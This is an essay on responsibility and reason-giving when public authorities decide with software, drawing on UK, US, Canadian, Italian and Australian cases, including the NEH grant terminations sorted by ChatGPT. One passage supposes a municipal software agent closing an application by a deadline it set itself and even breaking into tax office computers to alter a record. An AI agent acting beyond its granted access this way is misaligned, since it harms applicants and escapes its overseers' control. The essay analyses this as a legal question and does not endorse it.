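# Responsibility and Reasons in Official Decisions Made by People and Machines Together

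## What does it mean to be responsible for an official decision made without a machine?

Public authorities decide who receives a benefit, a visa, a grant or a licence. For most of the history of modern government, officials made these decisions with forms, files and advice from colleagues. Administrative law, the law governing how public authorities act, developed around that way of working. Software now does part of the work. It may sort applications by risk, recommend an outcome, write the letter, or issue the decision without anyone looking at the file. The UK Supreme Court justice Philip Sales, in *AI and Public Law* (2025), cites a 2024 survey by Britain's National Audit Office in which few government bodies had adopted artificial intelligence widely but 70 per cent were piloting or planning to use it.

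In a manual decision, officials prepare and make the decision, and no software scores, recommends, drafts or decides. In a hybrid decision, software scores, recommends or drafts, and an official takes the final step. In a fully automated decision, software issues the decision and no official considers the individual case. Lawyers commonly think that moving from one kind of decision to another doesn't change who is responsible. Testing that view first requires an accurate account of manual decisions, which involve more people than the phrase "an official decided" suggests.

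### Parent A's file

Lawyers who write about automation in government use an example from Denmark. Danish law requires municipalities to compensate a parent who loses earnings while caring at home for a child under 18 with a substantial and permanent impairment or a "serious, chronic or long-term illness". The child's condition must make care at home necessary, and it must make most sense for the mother or father to provide that care. In the example, Parent A applies and the municipality refuses because it finds that the child's illness is not "serious" within the meaning of the statute.

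Suppose a caseworker collected the medical records and opened a template, a standard letter that a municipal lawyer wrote years ago before moving to another job. Since "serious" leaves room for judgement, the caseworker looked up how colleagues had decided earlier cases of the same illness and found several refusals. A medical adviser, who never met the child, compared the symptoms with a list of qualifying diagnoses and wrote half a page. The caseworker filled in the template. The head of office read the draft, along with many others that day, and signed it. The staff used computers only for typing and filing, so this was a manual decision.

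Suppose also that the refusal was wrong. Doctors have changed how they diagnose the illness since those earlier refusals, and on the newer diagnosis it would count as serious. The adviser used an old list, the caseworker used old precedents, and the head of office didn't notice that either was out of date.

### Four questions about one refusal

If Parent A asks who is responsible for this, the question could mean at least four things.

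The question of responsibility could be about attribution, meaning whose act the refusal legally was. That is the easy question. The refusal was the municipality's act, so if Parent A appeals, the appeal is against the municipality's decision and not against the caseworker's reading of a precedent or the adviser's half page.

Or Parent A may want to know who has to explain and defend the refusal. This is answerability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask. The municipality owes an explanation to Parent A and, if the case gets that far, to a court. Within the municipality, the caseworker must likewise explain the draft to the head of office if asked, and the head of office must explain it to the director.

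Liability concerns who must compensate Parent A for the lost months or face a sanction for the mistake. A person is blameworthy if they deserve moral blame for what they did, which requires that they had some knowledge of what was going on and some control over it. An official who could not have known about the new diagnosis may have caused the refusal without deserving blame for it.

"Accountability" is often used for all four. Mark Bovens's 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which deals mainly with the European Union, defines it as a social relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can put questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, an ombudsman, a parliament or a superior. Consequences must be possible, even if none follow, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information.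 Bovens writes "consequences" instead of "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. Transparency alone does not meet the definition. When a municipality merely posts its refusal rates on a website, no particular forum has the job of examining the figures and acting on them.

On this definition, accountability includes answerability and also requires a forum with some power over the outcome. Liability is one possible consequence. The definition does not include blameworthiness, though a forum may well look for it.

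The staff who handled Parent A's file answer to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court would ask whether the refusal was lawful. An elected council might care more about cost, or about a story in the local paper. If the medical adviser is a doctor, a professional tribunal could ask whether relying on an old list met its standards. These forums use different criteria and can reach different verdicts on the same half page of advice.

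It follows that one person can bear one kind of responsibility without the others. Suppose the head of office checked the draft as carefully as could be expected and had no reason to suspect the list. The head of office is still answerable for the signature, and may have to explain it to the director, but is not to blame. Now suppose the caseworker had read about the new diagnosis and kept quiet because reopening the file would have taken all afternoon. The caseworker is then to blame, although the refusal is legally the municipality's, someone else signed it and the compensation will probably come out of public funds. A minister who answers in parliament for the mistake of an official in a distant office is answerable without being to blame. Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, draws a related distinction in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) between responsibility,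 which means having contributed to an outcome, and accountability, which means having to answer or suffer sanctions for it. He wants the two to match as far as possible. He also observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" for a failure usually suffer very little for it, and that the gesture often ends the search for whoever contributed.

### How the law gathers up the work of many people

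Courts and legislatures had to deal with decisions that many people worked on long before anyone used software to help make them. They mostly treated the work of the staff as the act of the authority.

The best-known British version is the Carltona doctrine. In 1943 a company called Carltona challenged an order requisitioning its factory. The statute gave the power to a minister, the Commissioner of Works, but an assistant secretary in the ministry had made the decision. The Court of Appeal held that this was lawful, because ministers had too many functions to perform them all personally and public business would stop if officials could not act for them. In constitutional terms the official's decision is the minister's decision. The minister keeps the power, rather than passing it to the official as one might to an agent or contractor, and answers to parliament for its use.

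The doctrine applies to officials quite far down the hierarchy. In *Oladehinde v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (1990), the House of Lords considered the case of a Nigerian student who had worked for two security firms in breach of the conditions of his stay. An immigration officer interviewed him after his arrest and reported by telephone to an immigration inspector. The inspector, acting for the Home Secretary, decided to deport him, and the officer served the notice the same day. The judges held that the Home Secretary could lawfully authorise inspectors to make such decisions, because they were civil servants in his department for whom he accepted responsibility.

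The case also raised the worry that the inspectors had only rubber-stamped what the officers had already settled. The same worry now comes up constantly about machines. Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without exercising one's own judgement, and a telephone call followed by immediate approval can look very like it. The House of Lords held that this complaint could not go before an immigration adjudicator and belonged in judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. It then dismissed the appeals. Judges do sometimes find that an official rubber-stamped a decision, and Sales refers to a 1992 case in which a Home Secretary had rubber-stamped other people's advice and made no decision of his own. Sales explains that improper delegation matters in law because it lets the person with the power "shuffle off" a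 responsibility that properly belongs to them.

There are also powers that officials, and even junior ministers, may not use in a minister's name. The UK Supreme Court case *R v Adams* (2020) concerned the internment without trial of the Irish republican Gerry Adams in 1973. A junior minister had made the detention order, and the Secretary of State had never considered the case personally. The court held the order invalid and quashed Adams's two convictions for trying to escape. Its main reason was that the legislation treated making an order and signing one as separate functions and described the order as the Secretary of State's own. The judges also gave weight to the seriousness of the power, since detention could be unlimited in time, and saw no evidence that deciding personally would have overburdened the Secretary of State.

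The government disliked the ruling. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), it called Carltona "a vital principle for Government" and proposed clauses that would treat such orders as having always been valid. The bill had its second reading in the House of Lords on 2 December 2026, according to 4ni's *Lords Debate Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2026), so the clauses were not yet law at that date. The government also argued in the statement that the Secretary of State would have reached exactly the same decisions on the same material. That may be true, but it makes no difference under the court's ruling. *Adams* shows that attribution can fail simply because the wrong person decided, even when the outcome would have been identical and nobody had behaved badly.

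The Carltona doctrine concerns British ministers, and a Danish municipality does not need it. But much the same reasoning applies there. Whatever the staff do in the course of their work on the file counts as an act of the municipality.

Compensation works in a similar way. Bovens notes that most Western countries hold organisations liable in civil and administrative law, and public bodies usually fall under the same rules. A court can then hold the authority liable without working out which official did what. *Virkavastuu julkishallinnon muuttuvassa toimintaympäristössä* (Mäntylä, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Finnish government of civil servants' liability, describes a system in which both the state and the official are formally liable, but in practice the public body pays first. The official owes only a reasonable share, and nothing if the negligence was slight, but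 loses this protection if the damage was intentional. Officials can also be criminally liable, though Finnish courts convict only a few dozen people a year of offences in office. Details vary between countries, but Parent A would usually do better to claim against the municipality than against the caseworker.

### The problem of many hands

So the law can place attribution, most of the answerability and most of the liability with the authority. It is harder to place all the blame there. A municipality can pay, apologise and change its template, but if Parent A wants to know which person did wrong, naming the municipality does not really answer the question.

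Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual responses, which are to hold the person at the top of the hierarchy responsible or to spread responsibility over the whole group. He argued that both distort the idea of responsibility because they ignore what each person did and could have done. He proposed judging officials individually by a causal test and a volitional test, and closely examining the excuses they offer under each.

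In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The ordinary test of causation asks whether the outcome would have happened without the act. This test is too simple for Parent A's case, where the adviser's half page and the old precedents were each enough to produce a refusal. Because the refusal would have happened without either one, the test absurdly implies that neither was a cause. Thompson therefore adopts a modified test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act is a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. By this test, the adviser's and the caseworker's acts were both causes of the refusal.

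By the same reasoning, officials are not excused by the common claim that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". The claim is often true, because people in an office are replaceable. But if it excused the head of office, it would also excuse whoever would have signed instead, and so on until nobody was responsible.

Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Keeping up with diagnoses is arguably a medical adviser's job, so the adviser's ignorance looks negligent. The head of office's case is less clear. Thompson requires only that mistakes of that kind were likely, not that the manager foresaw the particular one, and any experienced manager knows that precedents become outdated. As for compulsion, the caseworker might say that an impossible workload left no choice. Thompson replies that officials who say this usually mean that all their options were bad.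 Bad options limit what we can blame someone for, but the caseworker could still have written "please check whether this list is current" in the margin.

All this recovers more individual blame than one might expect, but it may not recover enough. Thompson concedes that in disasters such as the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the harm exceeds the total for which individuals can fairly be blamed. A single refused claim does far less harm, but an outdated list that sits in a shared folder for ten years could produce hundreds of refusals, each resulting from a small and forgivable lapse. Bovens writes that organisations in such cases end up acting through "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The template written by a lawyer who has since left is a fair example.

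For compensation, it is simpler to hold only the municipality responsible. Thompson accepts fining or suing organisations, but he objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because then either all employees are equally guilty or all are excused, including the one who knew and kept quiet. That seems right about blame. It has less force for Parent A, who mainly needs the money and, as an outsider, can hardly reconstruct who did what. Bovens similarly considers it morally better to judge each official by his or her own contribution, but he observes that courts often go after the organisation because then they do not have to search for the individuals responsible.

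Thompson proposes that, after a failure, investigators should separate individual errors from defects in the organisation, and somebody should then get the specific job of watching for those defects in future. In the municipality, one official with enough time and independence might check the list of diagnoses against current medicine every year. If the list is out of date again, everyone will know whom to ask. Thompson admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more people.

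Decisions made without a machine, then, can also involve rubber-stamping, outdated sources and harm that nobody is fully to blame for. Officials have rarely weighed every fact alone, so that ideal is a poor standard for judging a machine-assisted refusal.

### The same refusal, four times

To show what a machine might change, the versions of the case with a machine keep everything else the same, including the child, the illness, the statute, the refusal and the mistake. The mistake carries over because the software learned the old diagnosis from the municipality's earlier decisions.

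| Version | What the software does | What officials do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing beyond typing and filing | The caseworker drafts with the adviser's help, and the head of office signs |
| Hybrid, with a risk score | Compares the application with past ones and gives it a high score for the risk that it fails the legal conditions | The caseworker sees the score and drafts a refusal, and the head of office signs |
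| Hybrid, with a machine-written draft | Finds similar decisions and writes the whole letter, reasons included | The head of office reads the draft, can change it, and signs |
| Fully automated | Applies its settings to the application and issues the refusal | Nobody considers Parent A's case before the letter goes out |

According to the claim of unchanged responsibility, a machine's part in a decision changes neither who answers for the decision nor what reasons the authority owes. For Parent A, this would mean that the same body answers for the refusal in all four rows of the table and owes Parent A the same reasons in each.

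Whether that claim is true may depend on which of the four questions "who answers for it" refers to. The claim looks strongest for attribution. The municipality's name is at the top of the letter in every version, and if the work of a caseworker, an adviser and a long-gone lawyer can all count as the municipality's act, it is at least natural to think its software's output can too.

Automation seems to change who is blameworthy. In the manual version, the caseworker chose the old precedents and the adviser chose the old list, so we can ask what each of them knew and controlled. In the fully automated version, neither of them handled the file. If anyone is to blame, it is probably someone who bought the software, prepared its training data or decided that nobody needed to check its letters, and that person may never have heard of the illness. The municipality could be exactly as responsible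 as before in the sense of attribution, even if other people are now to blame or nobody had enough knowledge and control to be blamed.

If a director has the software adjusted to refuse borderline claims because the budget is tight, the director is as blameworthy as if they had sent caseworkers the same instruction in a memo. Whether a letter that no official considered is a valid decision of the municipality is a separate question, and a court might well say that it is not.

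## Can an authority say that the machine made the decision?

If Parent A appeals against a refusal that software produced, the municipality might reply that the software made the mistake, so the complaint is really about the software. Lawyers for the US government came close to making this argument in a dispute over research grants, as did an airline in Canada. Both lost. Their cases show fairly clearly when a machine's output counts as the act of the organisation that uses it, but they are less clear about an organisation that bought its criteria, took them from another authority, or let the software choose its own steps.

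### How 1,400 grants ended

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, gives grants for research, books, archives and museums. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grant holders received notices that their grants, worth over $100 million in total, had ended. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued, and on 7 May 2026 a federal district court in New York ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) used internal emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how a chatbot's answers became official decisions.

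In January 2025 President Trump had ordered agencies to end spending on "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), a label for efforts to include historically excluded groups. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, took over the review. Neither had worked in government or with grants before. Fox also looked for reasons to end the grants that staff had marked "not applicable".

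Using a standard prompt, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to reply factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and adding a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT returned a "Yes" for digitising old Boston Pops concerts, for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, for a museum pavilion with a whale skeleton and for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans. It returned a "No" for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas, with the explanation that the programme "focuses on veterans".

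Fox copied the answers word for word into his spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings, and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman of the NEH. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that a project should keep its money if its rationale showed no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then drafted the termination notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the NEH. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

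### "The devil made me do it"

As McMahon reports the argument, the government suggested in court that ChatGPT, not the government, had done any sorting by viewpoint. The passages she quotes from its brief are milder. In them, the government says that Fox "only used ChatGPT" to bring out how a grant might relate to DEI and to "inform" the rationale. Fox himself called the answers an "intermediary step". The US Constitution forbids the government to withdraw a grant because it dislikes the viewpoint expressed, and it almost never allows the government to classify people by race. Attributing the classifications to ChatGPT, which the Constitution does not bind, would therefore have helped the government a great deal.

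McMahon was reminded of Geraldine Jones, a character played by the comedian Flip Wilson, who excused her behaviour by saying that the devil had made her do it. ChatGPT, McMahon wrote, was "the Government's chosen instrument", and she saw no distinction between the two. DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, which was whether a grant related to DEI at all. It had then used the answers to justify ending one grant after another. The government could not point to a single case in which Fox had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. Under oath, he defended some of the rationales, agreeing, for example, that a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI". SDNY Blog, a law blog, also emphasizes the lack of any meaningful check on whether the rationales made sense.

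Some of these facts concern DOGE's control before the output existed, when it chose the tool and the question. Others concern what officials did with the output. McMahon relies on both when she discusses viewpoint, but she states a broader rule when she discusses discrimination by race and sex. If the government "adopts AI-generated classifications as part of its official actions", they are its own for constitutional purposes, and it cannot treat them as the act of "some independent, intervening actor". On that wording, adoption is enough, even if officials had no control over how the output was produced. The broader rule matters more for ordinary administration, since a caseworker who uses a risk score will rarely have written the prompt or chosen the software. It is also the less tested of the two, because in this case DOGE chose the tool, asked the question and used the answers.

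The government would have had a better argument if the prompt had been neutral. If it had asked only whether a project was good value for money, and officials had cancelled grants because ChatGPT marked down projects on Black history, the cancellations would still have been the government's act. But under US law, a neutral policy with unequal effects violates equal protection only if it has a discriminatory purpose, and such a purpose is harder to find in officials who asked a neutral question. So an act can belong to an authority while the motive is in doubt. At the NEH, the spreadsheet removed that doubt. One entry justified a "Yes" for a film about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, on the ground that it explored an event that had "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox saw nothing wrong with that rationale and testified that the film focused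 on "a singular race".

### The government's decision, but not the agency's

Attributing the classifications to the government leaves open which part of it made the decision. McMahon also held that the terminations were *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the legal powers of whoever made them. Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's chairperson and none to DOGE. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not, and he had been unable to save the ones he wanted to. A senior NEH official had told grant holders at the time that "this was not an agency decision". McMahon called McDonald's name on the notices a "fig leaf".

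The terminations therefore failed in much the same way as the detention order in *Adams*, where a junior minister had made a decision that belonged to the Secretary of State. Even if Fox had read every description and written every rationale himself, without ChatGPT, DOGE would still have lacked the power to end the grants, and the terminations would still have punished people for their viewpoints. Several hundred grants never received a DEI label. DOGE ended them because the Biden administration had awarded them, and McMahon held that this was unconstitutional too.

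If McDonald had typed the same prompt himself and freely decided to act on the answers, the objection that DOGE had taken over his decision would disappear. The constitutional objections would remain. The government could again blame ChatGPT for the classifications, but the "chosen instrument" reply answers that argument whichever official typed the prompt. Whether the NEH had the power to use a chatbot for this purpose is a separate question.

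McMahon declared that the terminations had no legal effect. She still ordered the government to rescind the notices and write to every affected grant holder, though she did not order it to pay the money immediately. Evidently, the government can be responsible for an act, and have to undo it, even if the act was never legally valid.

McMahon's ruling is a trial court judgment, so it does not bind other judges, and a higher court could disagree. The American Council of Learned Societies had already appealed in August 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, but that appeal concerned an earlier ruling in which McMahon had dismissed some of its claims, not her reasoning about ChatGPT, which came nine months later.

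### An airline's chatbot and Italy's teachers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), nobody at the airline had adopted the machine's output. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after the death of a grandmother and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the site, the airline did not give such reductions after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

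The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot is part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

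The airline was responsible for the chatbot's answer because it had put the chatbot on its website to answer customers, even though the answer contradicted the airline's own policy. No employee had copied the answer into a spreadsheet or acted on it, as Fox did. A fully automated refusal to Parent A would be similar, because the municipality has installed the software to issue letters in its name, even though no official takes up the output.

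*Moffatt* gives limited support to a rule about public authorities. It decided a small claim against a private company, other courts need not follow it, and the tribunal addressed attribution only as a step in deciding about compensation. Still, it is hard to see why a municipality should be freer than an airline to disown what its software tells people.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, came to the question from the other side. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts around the country. Some teachers found themselves far from home, in posts that did not match their preferences or their place in the rankings, and nobody could tell them why. In April 2019 the court treated the algorithm itself as an administrative act in digital form. Ordinary principles of administrative law therefore applied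 to it, and judges could review it fully. In a further ruling that December, the court set two minimum conditions for using an algorithm in a public decision. People must be able to know the method and its criteria, and the decision must be attributable to the body that holds the legal power. That body must also be able to check whether the algorithm's choices and results are logical and lawful. (Italy's AI law of 2025 goes further and makes the human decision-maker solely responsible.)

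McMahon and the Canadian tribunal hold that an organisation cannot escape attribution, while the Italian rulings require an authority to ensure that a decision is attributable to it. On McMahon's reasoning, a ministry that does not know how its software reached a result still makes that result its own by acting on it. On the Italian reasoning, an affected teacher could also argue that the decision is unlawful because the competent body could not check it. Neither approach lets the ministry redirect the teacher's complaint to the software company.

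### When is the output the authority's own?

The rulings fit a test under which a machine's output is an authority's own if officials adopt it in a decision, or if the authority has set up the machine to act in its name. Hybrid decisions meet the first condition because an official acts on the machine's score or draft, and fully automated decisions meet the second because the authority put the software to work in advance. The output is the authority's own even if nobody wanted or foresaw it. The test only identifies whose act it is, and the act may still be unlawful, for instance because the authority could not check it.

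Suppose the municipality buys a program whose vendor decided which diagnoses count as "serious", and perhaps nobody at the municipality has ever seen that criterion. Two of the facts that McMahon stressed, the prompt and the criterion, are then missing.

The refusal is still the municipality's, because it chose the program and sends out the results as its own. The NEH case is similar. Fox had supplied only a label, although McMahon wrote that DOGE had "defined the operative viewpoint-based criterion". What counted as DEI in practice depended on a model that a private company had trained, and Fox did not know how the model interpreted the term. McMahon treated his ignorance as part of what was wrong with the process. That seems right, because otherwise an authority could shed responsibility by buying software it does not understand. The vendor may well owe the municipality something under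 their contract, but that is between the two of them. If the vendor keeps the criterion secret even from the municipality, the Italian condition becomes a real problem, because the municipality cannot check whether the result is lawful.

A national agency might calculate the risk score and send it to the municipality. Whose decision it is then depends on whether the municipality is free to depart from the score. If a caseworker can set the score aside but chooses to base a refusal on it, the refusal is the municipality's, just as it was when the medical adviser's half page led to the refusal.

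DOGE sent McDonald lists with an answer already beside each grant, much as an agency might send a municipality its scores, but unlike the municipality, he could not overrule them. If he had been free to strike out entries and had then approved the rest, there would have been a good case for calling the terminations the NEH's own, even though DOGE had drawn up the lists.

Sometimes a statute openly obliges one authority to accept another's finding. It is then more accurate to say that the agency made the finding and the municipality made the refusal. Parent A may have to challenge both, perhaps in different places, but at least knows whom to challenge. It is worse when the score is officially advisory but nobody in the municipality dares to depart from it. The letter still comes from the municipality, so the appeal goes there. But Parent A can object, as the grant holders did, that the body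 with the legal power never really used it.

Software agents, which carry out a task by choosing their own steps, are the hardest case. Suppose the municipality tells an agent to clear a backlog of applications and gives it access to the files and to email. The agent writes to Parent A for a missing medical record, sets a three-day deadline, and closes the application as withdrawn when no reply comes. No official chose the deadline, wrote the rule that missing it counts as withdrawal, or approved the closure.

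The closure is still the municipality's act, because the agent was doing the kind of work the municipality had given it. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's promise of a late refund, even though the airline had not told the chatbot to promise such refunds and its written policy did not allow them.

The test gets less certain as the agent moves away from its task. Suppose the agent finds a way into the tax office's computers and changes Parent A's record there. When an employee does something like this, courts in many countries ask how closely the act was connected with the job. A sensible test for agents might be whether the access and instructions that the municipality gave created the risk of such an act. None of the three courts had to decide this question. If an outsider takes control of the agent, its letter looks more like a forgery on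 the municipality's notepaper. Even then, the municipality would have to tell Parent A that the letter was worthless, and it might still be liable for leaving the agent unprotected.

### Would it be different with a human contractor?

Suppose Fox had paid a temp agency to read the descriptions, with the same question and the same limit of 120 characters. If he had then copied the temps' answers into his spreadsheet without checking them, blaming the temps would have been no better an excuse than blaming the machine. The reasoning about adopting an answer is therefore the same whether the answer comes from a person or a machine.

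The case is different when a contractor makes the final decision, because a contractor, unlike a machine, is a person or company with its own duties and judgement. American courts only sometimes attribute a contractor's acts to the state. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a private doctor whom North Carolina had hired to treat prisoners acted for the state. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), private nursing homes had decided to move patients to facilities that provided less care, and the state then adjusted the patients' public benefits. The Court held that the homes, not the state, had made the transfer decisions, because those decisions rested on the judgement of private doctors applying professional standards that the state had not set.

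So the government can sometimes truthfully say that a contractor made the decision. It would be much harder to say this of ChatGPT, which has no professional standing or legal duties of its own and which nobody can sue. A company that runs such a system could perhaps take the nursing homes' place if it made its own decisions and the state merely responded to them, but that would be an argument about the company, not the software. When the municipality replaces a contractor with software, it loses one of the few ways it had of saying that somebody else decided.

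## May an official hand a decision to a machine at all?

A refusal that software sends to Parent A is the municipality's act, but the municipality may have had no legal power to let software decide. Parent A's lawyer could argue that the refusal is unlawful because the statute gave the decision to people.

Sales thinks an authority should settle this before it automates anything. He argues from English law, using rules that judges developed for human staff.

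### Passing on a power

When legislation gives a decision to a particular person, that person may not pass it to anyone else without legal authority. The Carltona doctrine lets ministers act through their civil servants, and many statutes let public bodies delegate decisions to their employees.

Sales then argues that neither kind of permission automatically covers software. Legislators who allowed delegation to "an officer" had people in mind, and even in modern statutes they have very often not considered automated decisions. Under Carltona, an official's decision counts as the minister's, which assumes that an official has decided something. That assumption is an obstacle even if the practical case for Carltona, that a minister cannot decide everything personally, supports software just as well. Sales expects that courts will have to consider whether a system's output is legally a "decision".

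How much this matters depends on what the officials still do. Sales sees no great difficulty in a hybrid decision if the official takes an active part, but does see one when nobody looks at the individual case or when an official only supervises the system as a whole.

### Keeping an open mind about the individual case

Many statutes give officials discretion, which means a choice between lawful outcomes. An official may follow a policy when making that choice, but refusing to consider exceptions is unlawful and is known as "fettering" the discretion.

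In the leading English case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the ministry could subsidise industrial equipment but had a policy of paying nothing for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, and the ministry refused it a grant. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because a ministry with many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it will still listen to someone with something new to say.

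A program could apply the £25 limit perfectly but might be unable to take British Oxygen's arguments into account. Sales worries about this because automated systems apply fixed criteria, or one statistical model, to everyone, and sooner or later someone will have a relevant circumstance that nobody prepared the system for. He also doubts that present systems are suited to judgements such as whether someone is "of good character". He concludes that automating a discretionary decision may be unlawful without oversight by the person who holds the power, and that software should perhaps only flag cases for closer attention.

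This objection is strongest against simple programs. A language model can read a letter from Parent A about an unusual complication and take it into account, even if no programmer anticipated that complication. But the more judgement the software exercises, the more the official appears to have given away the discretion. Better software therefore does not remove the need for legal authority, because a program flexible enough to avoid the problem of fettering raises the problem of delegation.

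Sales also sees value in consistency. English law has become more favourable to policies that officials apply consistently, with room for exceptions, because people can then predict decisions and expect equal treatment. The UK Supreme Court has held that in some circumstances applicants have a right to a decision under the policy the state has adopted. An immigration or welfare office makes too many decisions for an official to compare each one with all the others, but software can.

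That consistency is an advantage, since two caseworkers can treat identical files differently. But it does not help Parent A, because the caseworker in the manual version was consistent too, and the mistake came from the old precedents. Somebody has to be able to notice when a consistent policy no longer fits.

### A letter without a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a decision requires someone to have thought about it. Joseph Pintarich had filed several tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, handled the request and spoke to Pintarich by telephone. Pintarich remembered him saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over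 and done with". Pintarich asked for that in writing to take to the bank. According to Celantano's note of the call, Pintarich was to pay the tax while the office considered the interest.

In a letter sent on 8 December under a Deputy Commissioner's name, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January, a "payout figure" that included an estimated amount of interest. Celantano had typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and a computer had generated the text. He did not read the letter before it went out, and he could not later explain how the sentence about interest had got there. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then told him it was still considering the interest, and in May 2015 it demanded about $345,000 more. A year later it waived part of the interest.

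Pintarich argued that the office had already waived the interest in its letter and could not decide the matter again. Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed that this was the natural reading of the letter, but they ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expresses the conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he could not waive more than $75,000, and nobody else had considered the request. The tax office had therefore not decided to waive the interest when it sent the letter.

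The third judge, Kerr, would have ruled for Pintarich. Kerr looked at what the office had done rather than at what Celantano had thought. An officer with the authority to waive the interest had dealt with the request in the ordinary course of his work and had a letter sent that anyone would have taken for a decision. Kerr reasoned that the result would have been the same if Celantano had dictated a letter, a typist had made a mistake, and he had signed it without checking. A court's order is likewise a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge intended, and there are procedures for correcting it. Kerr did not think that every official-looking paper counts as a decision. People may ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, for example, because he has no authority to issue one.

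Kerr also thought the majority's definition was becoming out of date because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. If every decision needs a human mental process, the outputs of those systems are not decisions.

The majority admitted that the result might seem unfair and that people might be unable to rely on official letters, but they expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted this, since officials increasingly depend on automated systems. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

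### Who may rely on the letter?

Nobody in *Pintarich* disputed that the Australian tax office had sent the letter, but the office successfully argued that the letter did not express a decision. The taxpayer still owed the interest, even though he had relied on the letter. Air Canada, by contrast, had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's mistake about a refund.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the Australian judges because the legal claims differed. The airline's customer claimed damages for misleading information, whereas Pintarich claimed that the office had used up a legal power. During the appeal, the judges suggested that a contract or his reliance on the letter might bind the office. Pintarich then tried to add those arguments, but it was too late to do so fairly, and the court never decided whether they were sound. It therefore remains uncertain whether a citizen can rely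 on such a letter, and that uncertainty alone can harm someone who has just taken out a loan.

Taken literally, the majority's test means that if software refuses Parent A's application and no official considers it, there is no decision, because no one has gone through a mental process. In theory, the application would still be waiting. The municipality might want to use that argument when its software grants too much money, and Parent A might want to use it when the software refuses. But the majority accepted that their definition might not fit every legal issue. They set aside earlier cases about whether a citizen had a "decision" to challenge, so a refusal like Parent A's might well remain open to challenge. A person might then be able to appeal against a machine's refusal but unable to depend on its approval, which would be an unattractive result.

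Kerr's example of the typist bears on the claim that responsibility is unchanged. On the majority's reasoning, a careless typist could also have produced a letter without a decision. The template made it easier for a letter to differ from what the official had concluded, but this could already happen without one. A fully automated system produces every letter without an official having reached a conclusion.

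### Treating the output as an official's decision

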